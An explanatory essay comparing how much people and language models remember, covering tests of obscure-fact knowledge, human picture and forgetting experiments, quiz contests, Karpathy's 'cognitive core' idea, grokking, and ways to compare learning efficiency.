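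Newer models of the same size did hardly any better. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Li compared this with scores that developers had published for other tests:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about advanced science | 2.0 points |
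| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning and academic knowledge | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge and some reasoning | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.03 points |
| Li's test | Obscure facts | 0.1 points |

Li concludes that developers can compress reasoning into fewer parameters but can't compress facts. A network may at first use more parameters than it needs to store a procedure such as long division, and better training could reduce that number. A founding year within the past five centuries takes about nine bits to store, however well the network is trained. This agrees with the counting argument for rules and lists, and with the ceiling of about two bits per parameter found in controlled experiments.

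An independent reanalysis of an earlier version of Li's data also found little or no progress on obscure facts. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) allowed for differences between developers and model families, and left out the models that Li had used to sort the questions. It found a change over time of at most 0.4 points a month in either direction. If the model size needed for a given level of knowledge had halved every three and a half months, as some researchers estimate for general ability, the gain would have been about 1.2 points a month.

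Other parts of the study held up less well. Sturb and LawrenceC judged about 9% of the questions to be flawed and found that the scoring code didn't match the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed with the criticisms, explained that AI agents had produced the study in about four days, and revised it. The new estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, which is too wide for the test to be a good way to estimate the size of a model when it hasn't been disclosed.

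Even the sounder result doesn't show that models have run out of room for facts. At a generous 50 bits each, the 1,400 answers would take 70,000 bits, or about 35,000 parameters, while the smallest open model in the study has 135 million. Any of these models could have learned every answer if its developers had repeated those facts often enough in training. The models scored low mainly because of which facts appeared in their training text and how often. Scores may have stayed flat because developers focused on reasoning and software skills.

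Some progress could also go unmeasured because models decline to answer questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model declined 15%. If newer open models are also more cautious, their scores understate what they have stored. The margin of error also allows for a real gain of up to about four points a year, as much as if the models grew 1.8 times larger each year.

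The evidence that reasoning ability can be compressed into smaller networks also has a weakness. Popular tests end up in training data, so some of the gains on GPQA and MMLU may come from practice on similar questions. If so, scores at a fixed model size have risen partly because developers have learned what to train on, and the same effort could improve a small model's recall of chosen facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that developers could do this by repeating those facts in varied wording and marking the text that contains them. The facts would still take up their full number of bits, so a network that was already full could learn them only by losing something else.

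## How people remember facts, and why trivia favours machines

A neural network usually needs many training examples of a fact, in varied wording, before it can answer questions about it. People remember many things after a single exposure, including events in their own lives. This ability has been tested most thoroughly with pictures.

### Thousands of pictures, seen once

In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. They then saw 160 pairs, each with one old picture and one new, and picked the old one 83% of the time. Someone who recognised two-thirds of the pictures and guessed the rest would score about the same, so Standing estimated that the students had retained 6,600 pictures.

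Other groups saw 1,000 items and took the test two days later. They remembered an estimated 880 striking photographs (of a crashed plane, for example), 770 ordinary photographs, or 615 single words. Standing found no sign of an upper limit on how many items people could remember. When people saw ten times as many ordinary photographs, they remembered about 8.5 times as many.

Choosing between two very different pictures doesn't take a detailed memory. Someone who remembers only "a wedding" can reject a beach. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, made the choice harder. Fourteen people saw 2,500 objects for three seconds each, and then had to tell each old picture from a new one:

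| The new picture showed | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A different kind of object | 92.5% |
| Another object of the same kind | 87.6% |
| The same object in a different state or pose | 87.2% |

So people had remembered a good deal of detail. The conditions made this easier, though, because nearly every object was of a different kind, so few memories could be confused. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* reports that when other researchers showed people 400 pictures of doors, accuracy was about 85%, and it fell by 20% once they removed the details around each door.

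Brady and colleagues also estimated how many bits each memory needs, using a method from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. In his model, the brain gives every picture a random code, and a person can't tell a new picture from an old one when their codes match. With about 14,000 possible codes, a new picture will share a code with one of the 2,500 old ones about 16% of the time. The person then has to guess and is wrong half the time, which gives 8% errors, close to the 7.5% that people made. Distinguishing 14,000 codes takes 13.8 bits. The harder choices raise the estimate to 17.8 bits per picture, or about 44,500 bits for the whole five-and-a-half-hour session.

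These bits measure how well people can tell pictures apart, which they can do without being able to describe a picture or name what was in it. Quiz questions are harder because people have to recall the answer with only the question as a cue.

### Forgetting

Arbitrary material without pictures is much harder to learn, and people lose it quickly. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment Hermann Ebbinghaus ran on himself in 1879 and 1880. Dros, the only participant, memorised lists of eight rows, each with 13 nonsense syllables such as "wes" and "niem". He read each row aloud until he could recite it once, which took about 31 readings. After a delay, he learned the whole list again.

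The researchers measured memory by "savings", the share of the original learning time that a person saves when relearning. If a list takes 30 minutes the first time and 20 minutes the second, the savings are one-third. The table includes Mack and Seitz, the two participants in an earlier German replication.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
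| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

All four lost more than half the benefit of learning within an hour, and then forgot more and more slowly. Dros's 4% is probably too low, because he learned those lists early in the experiment, when he was learning faster. Correcting for this raises it to about 14%. Four people is a very small sample, but their forgetting curves are much the same, even though the experiments span more than a century.

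The curve describes how people forget nonsense syllables and doesn't give a general rate of forgetting. *How Much Do People Forget?* (Thalheimer, 2010), a review by a learning consultant, found that people forgot between 0% and 94% of what they had learned, depending on the experiment. In tests given after three days to a week, the range was still 2% to 89%.

Repeating something more often helps people remember more of it initially but doesn't necessarily slow forgetting. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, people who heard sequences of tones more often recognised more of them at first and kept the same lead over the others as time passed. The timing of repetitions makes a bigger difference. Ebbinghaus found that 38 repetitions spread over three days helped him as much as 68 on a single day.

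Trying to recall something also helps people remember it more than rereading it does. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who read a passage four times remembered 40% of it a week later. Students who read it once and then tried three times to write it down from memory remembered 61%. People therefore remember a fact best when they encounter it, or have to recall it, at intervals. In everyday life, this happens often with the names of friends but hardly ever with the year a museum was founded.

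### How fast people memorise

People can hold only a few unrelated items in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that young adults can repeat back about seven items, and that this number hardly depends on how much information each item carries. A binary digit carries one bit and a word carries about ten, so seven words carry about ten times as much information as seven binary digits. Later research has consistently found that short-term memory holds fewer than ten items, according to Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005).

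Getting more than that into lasting memory takes time. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of how much information people handle in different activities and concluded that the typical rate is about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, produces ten characters of English a second, at about one bit each. The measure counts only differences that change the outcome, so it counts which key the typist presses but not how hard (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

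Memory competitions give the clearest figures for learning arbitrary material:

| Task | Performance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits, five minutes to study | 1,467 digits recalled | 5 bits per second |
| Order of a shuffled pack of cards | Recalled after 12.74 seconds of study | 18 bits per second |

These are world records by people who have trained for years. Many of them imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the route, which turns arbitrary material into the kind of scene people remember easily. Dros took about half an hour to learn a list of 104 syllables. Each syllable came from at most 2,100 possibilities, so it held at most 11 bits, and he learned about 0.6 bits per second.

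Even people said to have photographic memory seem to memorise information slowly. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. Zheng and Meister suppose that he remembered 1,000 buildings perfectly after 45 minutes, each in one of 1,000 possible styles. That would be 10,000 bits, or about four bits per second, and he actually gets some details wrong.

### A billion bits in a lifetime

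In 1986, Landauer estimated how much a person remembers in total. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, and were tested minutes or days later. The tests, often multiple choice, could detect even a vague memory. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never studied the material, so that he didn't count answers anyone could guess. He converted the difference into bits and divided it by the time spent studying.

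The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Brady and colleagues' session gives about the same rate, but this is weak confirmation because they borrowed Landauer's way of counting. Two bits per second for 16 hours a day over 70 years is about three billion bits. People forget some of that, and Landauer estimated that they retain around one billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle thinks this estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

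This estimate is roughly similar in size to a much older guess. In 1666 the scientist Robert Hooke multiplied his speed of thought by his lifespan, and credited himself with two billion bits and the average person with 100 million (Westbury, 2015).

The brain's connections could hold far more. Zheng and Meister count about 100 trillion of them and assume that the strength of each carries five bits, which makes 500 trillion bits, half a million times Landauer's figure. They call this a vast overestimate, because it supposes that any combination of strengths would make a working brain. But they also calculate that someone who memorised 10 bits every second, without sleep, for 100 years would take in only about 30 billion bits. On these figures, people are limited by how fast they can take in information long before they run out of room, so the brain doesn't need to store memories efficiently.

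The main objection is that experience may change the brain in ways a person can't report. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes changed how the kittens' brains responded to lines at different angles, but learning that lines fall within a 40-degree range out of a possible 180 takes only about two bits. This shows that general facts about how the world looks need few bits. We can't infer much from it about learning to recognise hundreds of faces or ride a bicycle, and Landauer didn't measure skills like cycling either. When he defended his estimate two years later, he titled the article *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

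Researchers have measured storage of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter in small networks. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. That is two to four thousand times Landauer's estimate for a person, but less than a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the brain's connections.

The comparison with Landauer's figure assumes that the rates from small networks hold in very large ones, and that the large network is full. Part of a real model's capacity goes to grammar and reasoning, and the networks that reached two bits per parameter were trained on every fact 1,000 times. A test of human memory measures only the details it covers, so harder tests produce higher estimates, as the ones with similar pictures did. If people retained the full 30 billion bits, the model's lead would shrink to about a hundredfold. The model would still lead after any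 of these corrections, but the size of its lead is uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction.

### Why models know more

Models know more than people, but not because they learn more from each exposure. When people and fine-tuned models learned the same made-up chess ranking, people needed about 80 exposures and the models about 280.

A model is exposed to facts far more often than a person is. Suppose a fact comes up once in every billion words. A person who hears or reads 200 million words by 18 has about a one in five chance of having come across it. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, would see it about 11,000 times. Even if the model learned a hundred times less from each exposure, it would be far more likely to recall the fact.

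People can't close this gap by reading more. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute. At that speed, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 270,000 years to read 11 trillion words.

Seeing more text helps a learner remember facts only if the learner has the capacity to store them. Small networks trained on huge corpora still miss most rare facts.

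Third, a model's memory is stable once training stops. Further training can damage old facts, but without it the weights don't change. A model that can recall a museum's founding year today will still be able to in five years, whereas a person who learned it once and never needed it will probably have forgotten it within a month.

Each of these advantages makes the other more useful. A person with a model's stable memory who read an ordinary amount would still not have come across most obscure facts, and a model that forgot as quickly as Ebbinghaus did would need repeated training on the same text.

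### Text in a model's input

A model can also answer from text in its input, without any lasting memory of it. People can hold only a few items in mind and must look back at the page for the rest. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a single sentence hidden in a million tokens of text more than 99% of the time. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read. The record holder for memorising binary digits had to recall 1,467 of them, and a current model could copy the same digits from its input.

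Finding one sentence is the easiest version of the task, and Gemini's accuracy dropped considerably when it had to find a hundred at once. The advantage also lasts only while the text is in the model's input. But it matters in any contest where a machine may consult documents, because the machine then needs to have memorised very little.

### Quiz contests

The most famous machine victory at trivia came in February 2011, when IBM's Watson, which Ferrucci and colleagues built, played *Jeopardy!* on television against two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson won $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. It had no internet connection, but for each clue it searched about 200 million pages of stored text, found candidate answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. It could also press its buzzer faster and more consistently than a person, so the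 prize money exaggerates its lead in knowledge.

Quiz bowl, a competition popular at American universities, tests knowledge more finely. Each question is several sentences long and moves from obscure clues to easy ones. Players may interrupt at any point, so a player who knows more can answer sooner. In a match at an AI conference in 2017, a system from the Japanese company Studio Ousia beat a team of six strong human players by 465 points to 200.

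Language models now answer questions without the stored pages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% on *Jeopardy!* clues, which people wrote for a human audience, but tests for models often use more obscure material. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, which its writers picked partly because OpenAI's models got them wrong. GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 38% correctly. In November 2025 Google reported 72% for Gemini 3 Pro on a corrected set of 1,000 of the questions.

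SimpleQA has no score for people answering from memory. One person answered 1,000 of its questions to check the official answers and agreed with 94% of them, which shows only that the answers are reliable. Someone answering unaided would probably do very badly.

### Where people still know more

Quizzes that people write for fun contain a lot of popular culture, and smaller models are noticeably worse at it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* tested 30 models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 8,640 questions from a free French quiz site, covering 288 topics. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one.

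Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters scored between 35% and 64%, and larger ones between 41% and 72%. History and geography were among the best subjects. On music, films, famous people and news, 18 of the 30 models scored below 50%. The small model Ministral-8B scored 27 percentage points lower on music than on history. Larger models often did better on the harder subjects, though not in every model family, and the gap between subjects remained.

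All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in southern India. Only four knew what appears on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. Random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers, so most models favoured a wrong one. Millions of people have seen the film, which shows the pin clearly. Encyclopedias give the measurements of buildings, but text about a film may mention a prop without saying what is on it. People also learn popular culture by watching and listening, whereas these models learned it mainly from text.

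The models' knowledge also depended on the language of the question. The researchers translated 3,300 of the questions into six European languages, and on average a model answered 52% of these questions correctly in some languages but not in others. Someone who speaks both French and English can normally state a fact they know in either language. The result fits the evidence that networks store a fact together with the way their training text expressed it.

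Five French speakers, colleagues of the researchers, then answered the questions on 12 topics: the six on which the models did best and the six on which they did worst. The models did better than the people on the first six, which included cities of the world, Microsoft and Alan Turing, but worse on the other six, which included French cheeses, animals and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard.

Difficulty also affected people and models differently. The quiz site labels questions as beginner, confirmed or expert. People's scores fell gradually from each level to the next on every kind of topic, but the models scored near 25% even on beginner questions about the topics they knew least. Someone who has eaten French cheese knows which one comes in red wax. A model trained on few texts about a subject may know neither the easy facts nor the hard ones, because they are easy or hard only for people who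 encounter the subject in daily life.

We can learn very little from this comparison about how much people know overall. Choosing the topics by the models' scores almost guaranteed that people would do relatively well on the models' worst topics. The participants were five French speakers, four French and one Belgian, with an average age of 30, so they had an obvious advantage on French cheese and French comedians. The models were all open and of modest size, and much larger ones would probably have known more.

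Some of the models' mistakes probably came from facts that they had not stored or could not retrieve. When the researchers gave two of the smaller models a web search tool, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 47% to 79% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 51% to 63%. Qwen probably gained more because it was more skilled at writing search queries and using the results.

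## Whether a poor memory helps people find rules

People remember few of the facts they come across, yet they can often work out a new rule from a handful of examples. Some researchers think that people find rules because they are bad at remembering examples.

### Karpathy's argument and Mowshowitz's reply

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known recent version of this idea in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had remarked that young children pick up languages easily but later remember almost nothing of their first years, while language models can recite Wikipedia pages but are slower to learn abstract concepts. Karpathy replied that people's poor memory is useful because someone who can't store every example has to look for the pattern behind them. Models can store the examples, and he thinks the remembered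 text distracts them.

He would therefore like developers to build a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the methods of thinking and solving problems, has lost most of its knowledge, and looks facts up when it needs them. He guesses that a billion parameters might be enough, compared with about a trillion in the leading models of the time. In his view, models are so large mainly because they train on poor internet text and use most of their parameters to compress it. He accepts that the core would need some general knowledge, since it couldn't think a problem through if it had to look everything up. In a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes, Karpathy also said that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He expects models to have to get larger before they can get smaller, because it will take large models to rewrite the data in a better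 form.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the idea of a cognitive core will prove wrong. He thinks knowledge is part of thinking, and that someone with his intelligence who knew far less would in practice be rather dumb. He also doubts that children are better learners than adults, because adults learn harder things, children spend an enormous amount of time on what they do learn, and evolution may have made languages especially easy for children. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, adds that people learn methods of reasoning from concrete examples, so a model without the examples might lose the methods too.

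When Karpathy wrote a program that replaced a standard component with his own version, coding models kept trying to put the standard one back. He and Mowshowitz agree that this was a problem, but Karpathy blames too much memory. Mowshowitz thinks the models' expectation was reasonable, since few programmers replace that component, but that they should have adjusted when told otherwise. On both accounts, the models had a strong expectation that was wrong in this case.

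The experiments on rule learning give little support to the idea that forgetting makes people find rules. In most of them, people could look back at the earlier examples or at their notes, so they didn't need to remember them. These experiments can't rule out that a poor memory might have given people a lifelong habit of looking for patterns. But among the people who learned the made-up chess ranking, those who kept the whole ranking in mind did better on new questions than those who didn't. More generally, people who do well on memory tests also tend to do well on reasoning tests.

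### Less is more

The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed a similar idea in 1990 to explain why people who start learning a language as children usually end up knowing it better than those who start as adults. She and Jacqueline Johnson had tested 46 Korean and Chinese speakers who had moved to the United States between the ages of three and 39. Those who arrived before the age of about seven judged English sentences as accurately as native speakers, and those who arrived later in childhood did worse the older they were when they arrived.

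Newport suggested that children learn languages better than adults because they take in less, a hypothesis she called "less is more". If a word has three parts of sound and three parts of meaning, an adult who remembers the whole word has 49 possible pairings to sort out, because there are seven ways to pick one or more of the sounds and seven ways to pick one or more of the meanings. A child who can hold only one sound and one meaning at a time has nine.

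In 1993 Jeffrey Elman seemed to find the same effect in a neural network. He trained it to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar in which verbs had to agree with their subjects, even when another clause came between them. The network failed to learn the grammar from the full mixture of simple and complex sentences, but succeeded when Elman started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. Parents don't teach language this way, so he went back to the full mixture and limited the network's memory instead. At first he erased its record of earlier words after every three or four words, then he allowed longer stretches as training went on, and the network succeeded again. It apparently learned basic things from the short stretches, such as which words are nouns, that it needed for the long ones.

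Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce this benefit in 1999 with similar networks and grammars. Their networks learned the language when trained on all of it from the start. Beginning with simple sentences made them worse, especially when the language also restricted which nouns could go with which verbs, as real languages do. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture partly because its weights started too close to zero.

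Later evidence also counts against starting small. Entrants to the BabyLM challenge have gained little or nothing from teaching their models easy material first. As children get older and their memories improve, they need fewer exposures to learn a word. In 2018 Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker analysed an online grammar test taken by about two-thirds of a million people. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about the age of 17, long after children's memories have far outgrown a toddler's. Starting a language early clearly helps, but a small memory is probably not the reason.

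### Grokking

A network can also memorise all of its examples and then, after much more training on the same examples, find the rule and begin to get new cases right. Researchers call this grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022. One of their networks learned a kind of division from half of the possible questions. It answered those questions almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half.

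In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. Their network had to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, about 3,830. It had memorised those answers after about 1,400 passes through the training set. After about 9,400 passes it still got most of the other questions wrong, but by 14,000 it got nearly all of them right.

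The weights showed that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and to add two numbers by combining their rotations. This method began to form soon after the network memorised the answers, long before it had any visible effect. The network then gradually lost the memorised answers.

The cause was weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the network keeps only the weights that training continues to reinforce. An answer between 0 and 112 takes 6.8 bits, so memorising all the training answers takes about 26,000 bits. The rotation method handles every question with the same few weights. Both methods give the right answers on the training set, but the rotation method uses smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, Nanda's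 networks memorised the training answers and never generalised.

Grokking therefore supports part of Karpathy's argument, since steady pressure to drop stored answers led the network to the rule. But the network still remembered every example when it found the rule, so a good memory didn't prevent it. Grokking also isn't a model of how people learn quickly, because by 14,000 passes the network had been shown examples more than 50 million times.

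### Small networks and large ones

If limited memory forces a learner to find rules, small networks should generalise better than large ones. Barron and White (2025) tested this with four transformers in *Too Big to Think*. They trained each one on single-digit addition and subtraction problems, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7, and then tested it ten times on each of those four. In a separate test, the networks had to memorise 50 capital cities.

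| Parameters | Correct answers on the missing sums | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 1,900 | 40 out of 40 | 8% |
| 5,300 to 6,200 | 0 out of 40 | 100% |
| 20,000 to 22,000 | 0 out of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 out of 40 | 100% |

The evidence for this pattern is weak because it rests on one pair of figures. The smallest network got no additions right with numbers above nine, so it hadn't learned to add. Barron and White tested the networks every 250 steps and reported each one's best result, which makes a network whose answers fluctuate look better than it is. They also chose the smallest network because it was the first size that could learn the arithmetic. When they trained the networks on sums and capitals together, none solved the missing sums. The largest network didn't grok either, even after 1.5 million steps, though its learning rate, which sets how much each update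 changes the weights, was far lower than the others'.

Other experiments suggest that large networks have trouble with rules mainly when training goes on too long. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Xinyi Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on facts from which others follow, as when A is B's father and B is C's father, so A must be C's grandfather. For each set of facts, networks above a certain size were no better at inferring the missing ones. These larger networks did equally well if training stopped at the right point, but with more training they began to fit the given facts too closely. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning, where larger models generally did better on new questions but got worse faster when overtrained.

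Inference can also need a larger network than storing facts does. Wang and Tan's group found that a network of the best size could handle at most about 0.008 bits of the information needed for inference per parameter, whereas networks can store two or more bits of factual information per parameter. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a network large enough for a simpler task could not fully learn one that required two steps of reasoning. The same experiments showed that a network can memorise wrong answers to some training questions and still keep a general method that works.

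Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested a more everyday kind of generalisation. Someone who learns that robins have a certain bone will expect sparrows to have it, but will be less sure about whales. The researchers invented eight creatures, grouped them into a family tree by shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary pretraining text of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One property appeared with only one creature, and they tested whether a model also gave that property a higher probability for the creature's closest relative.

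The models extended the property to the relative, but the larger ones did so less. The larger models also learned the stated facts faster, so Sobotka and colleagues suggest that they memorised the facts one by one and needed the family tree less. Another possible explanation is that the larger models drew the better conclusion. The models read about this property in each of 5,000 training steps, and the text never linked it to the relative. By the size principle, a learner should become more confident with each step that the property belongs only to that one creature.

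A second result from the same study is harder to reconcile with Karpathy's argument. Models that had already trained on more unrelated text generalised more along the family tree, so knowledge of other things seems to have helped.

### Taking the knowledge out

Karpathy's proposal also predicts that a model that has memorised less text should reason at least as well. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested something close to this by editing a model with 7 billion parameters. They split some of its weights into components and measured how much the model's loss depended on each one, averaged over a large sample of text. Components used for many kinds of text score high, and those that matter for only a few passages score low. They then removed the low-scoring components from three of the model's layers.

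| Task | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning hardly depends on the weights that store passages, which supports the idea of a separate core. But if memorised text had been interfering with the model's reasoning, removing it should have produced more than small, occasional gains. The edit also damaged arithmetic. On one problem the model wrote out the same steps as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Because the edit came after training, the experiment can't show whether a model that had never memorised the passages would have learned to reason better.

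Yair Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, kept facts out of their models from the start by marking the factual phrases in the training text and not training the models to predict them. While writing, such a model fetches the facts it needs from an index of text. One with 360 million parameters scored 21.7 on a set of hard factual questions, and 0.5 without access to the index. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3.

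On general tests of language understanding, the two kinds of model did about equally well. If storing facts took up capacity that a model could otherwise use for general ability, the look-up model should have done better. However, these models are very small, and the tests don't require much reasoning. The result shows that a small model can do without most stored facts, but not that it reasons better without them.

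### A very large network with very little data

In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen (2024) agrees that memorising gets in the way of abstraction but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about size. Gwern suggests training a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has connections, on only about 100 million words of very varied text. Ordinary training settles on the nearest solution that fits the data, usually a mixture of memorised cases and shortcuts. Repeatedly raising the learning rate to a high level and lowering it again would push the network out of such solutions until it reached a general one. A network of ordinary size might have no path to that solution. The large network would remember little and perform badly until late in its training, much as children do.

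Gwern calls the proposal "unlikely". Some of the evidence for it comes from people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who memorised whole books but couldn't explain many common proverbs. This evidence is weak, because most such people have brain injuries or other unusual conditions that could cause both the memory and the difficulty with abstraction. Gwern also points out that in memory-training experiments, remembering more seems to help people understand.

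The proposal can at least be tested on a small scale. Researchers could set aside the hardest 0.1% of a collection of arithmetic problems, train some small networks in the ordinary way and others with Gwern's method, and compare how quickly errors on the hard problems fall as training data increase. Gwern predicts that the networks trained with the new method will start out worse, improve faster and eventually overtake the others. Their weights should then contain a real method for doing arithmetic, as those of Nanda's network did. Another test would use image recognition. Tiny changes to a picture can fool most image networks, and Gwern expects the new method to prevent this even in small networks.

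In Sobotka's experiment larger models generalised less, and in Feigenbaum's Atari experiment a larger network scored lower. Both experiments used ordinary training, under which Gwern also expects an oversized network to memorise, so neither refutes Gwern's claim. They show that size alone won't produce the effect Gwern predicts.

### Two stores in the brain

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a theory in which good memory and abstraction work together. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, stores individual experiences quickly, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common.

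The reason for having two stores is that one learning rate can't do both jobs. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity, such as the usual size of a dog, and after each new example *x* updates its estimate *m* by

*m* ← *m* + ε(*x* − *m*).

If ε is 1, the learner remembers the latest dog exactly and nothing about the others. If ε is 0.01, the estimate is an average in which the last 300 dogs carry 95% of the weight, but no single dog affects it much.

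Fast learning in a single network also damages what the network already knows. McClelland and colleagues showed this with a network that had learned facts about plants, birds and fish. When they taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly, without mixing in other examples, it learned quickly but began to make mistakes about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the earlier examples, it learned more slowly but kept its old knowledge. The theory is that the hippocampus makes this mixing possible by storing new experiences and replaying them to the cortex, partly during sleep.

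Damage to the hippocampus weakens people's memory for examples, but it does not seem to make them better at abstracting. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed patients with severe amnesia a series of dot patterns, all variations on one hidden original. The patients then sorted new patterns into members and non-members of the group about as well as people without amnesia did, although they were much worse at recognising the patterns they had seen.

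In the theory, a better memory gives the slow store more to learn from. Language models have rough equivalents of the two stores. Karpathy compares the text in a model's input to working memory, and what its weights retain to a hazy recollection. But a model doesn't normally replay its input to train its weights. When developers train a model on new material, replaying earlier material helps it keep what it knew, as it did for the penguin network. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), models near their capacity forget more, but replay matters more than spare capacity.

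### What is left of the claim

The idea that a poor memory helps people find rules holds up best as a claim about pressure against storing examples separately. A network under steady pressure to keep its weights small can replace thousands of memorised answers with one rule. This doesn't require a poor memory overall, since a network can keep a general method alongside individual exceptions. People and small transformers both learned a rule and separate answers when their training mixed varied and repeated examples.

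Karpathy's stronger claim, that people generalise well because they remember badly, has little direct support. Vitaly Feldman's work on rare cases showed that a learner that ignores examples it has seen only once will make more mistakes on new examples. A cognitive core that sheds knowledge would therefore have to look up unusual cases as well as facts.

We don't yet know whether a small model with access to a library could reason as well as a large one. Two findings give some support to Karpathy's view that it could. Li found that reasoning scores have risen at a fixed model size while knowledge of obscure facts hasn't, and logical reasoning survived Merullo's edit. The experiments in which inference needed larger networks than recall did are evidence against his view.

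## How to judge a learning system

A small model that looks facts up and a large one that has memorised them could get the same score on a test, and the score wouldn't show which learns faster. This is why Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar point about language tests, which measure how well a system does a task but not how quickly it can use what it knows to learn a new one.

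### Equal scores from different learners

Suppose two systems practise the same kind of four-choice question. System A has already read widely about the subject, while system B starts by guessing.

| Examples | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 72% | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| System B | 25% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 90% |

A and B would score the same on a test after 10,000 examples. But A needs 1,000 examples to reach 80% and B needs only 100, so B is ten times as efficient at that target. If the target is 70%, A needs no examples and B needs between 10 and 100, but that difference mostly reflects what A knew beforehand.

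We can also compare how much each system improves. Over the first 100 examples, A's error rate falls by a fifth (from 30% to 24%), while B's falls by nearly three-quarters (from 75% to 20%). This is good evidence that B learns faster, though A may already have known the easy answers and have only hard questions left.

The area under a learning curve is its average height, and which system has the higher average here depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If the five columns count equally, A averages 77.6% and B averages 66.6%. If the axis shows the number of examples on a linear scale, with straight lines between the points, A averages 84.3% and B averages 88.3%, because nine-tenths of the width lies between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, where B is ahead. Viering and Loog point out that this kind of average treats all the chosen sample sizes as equally likely to matter and doesn't show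 whether two curves cross, as these do.

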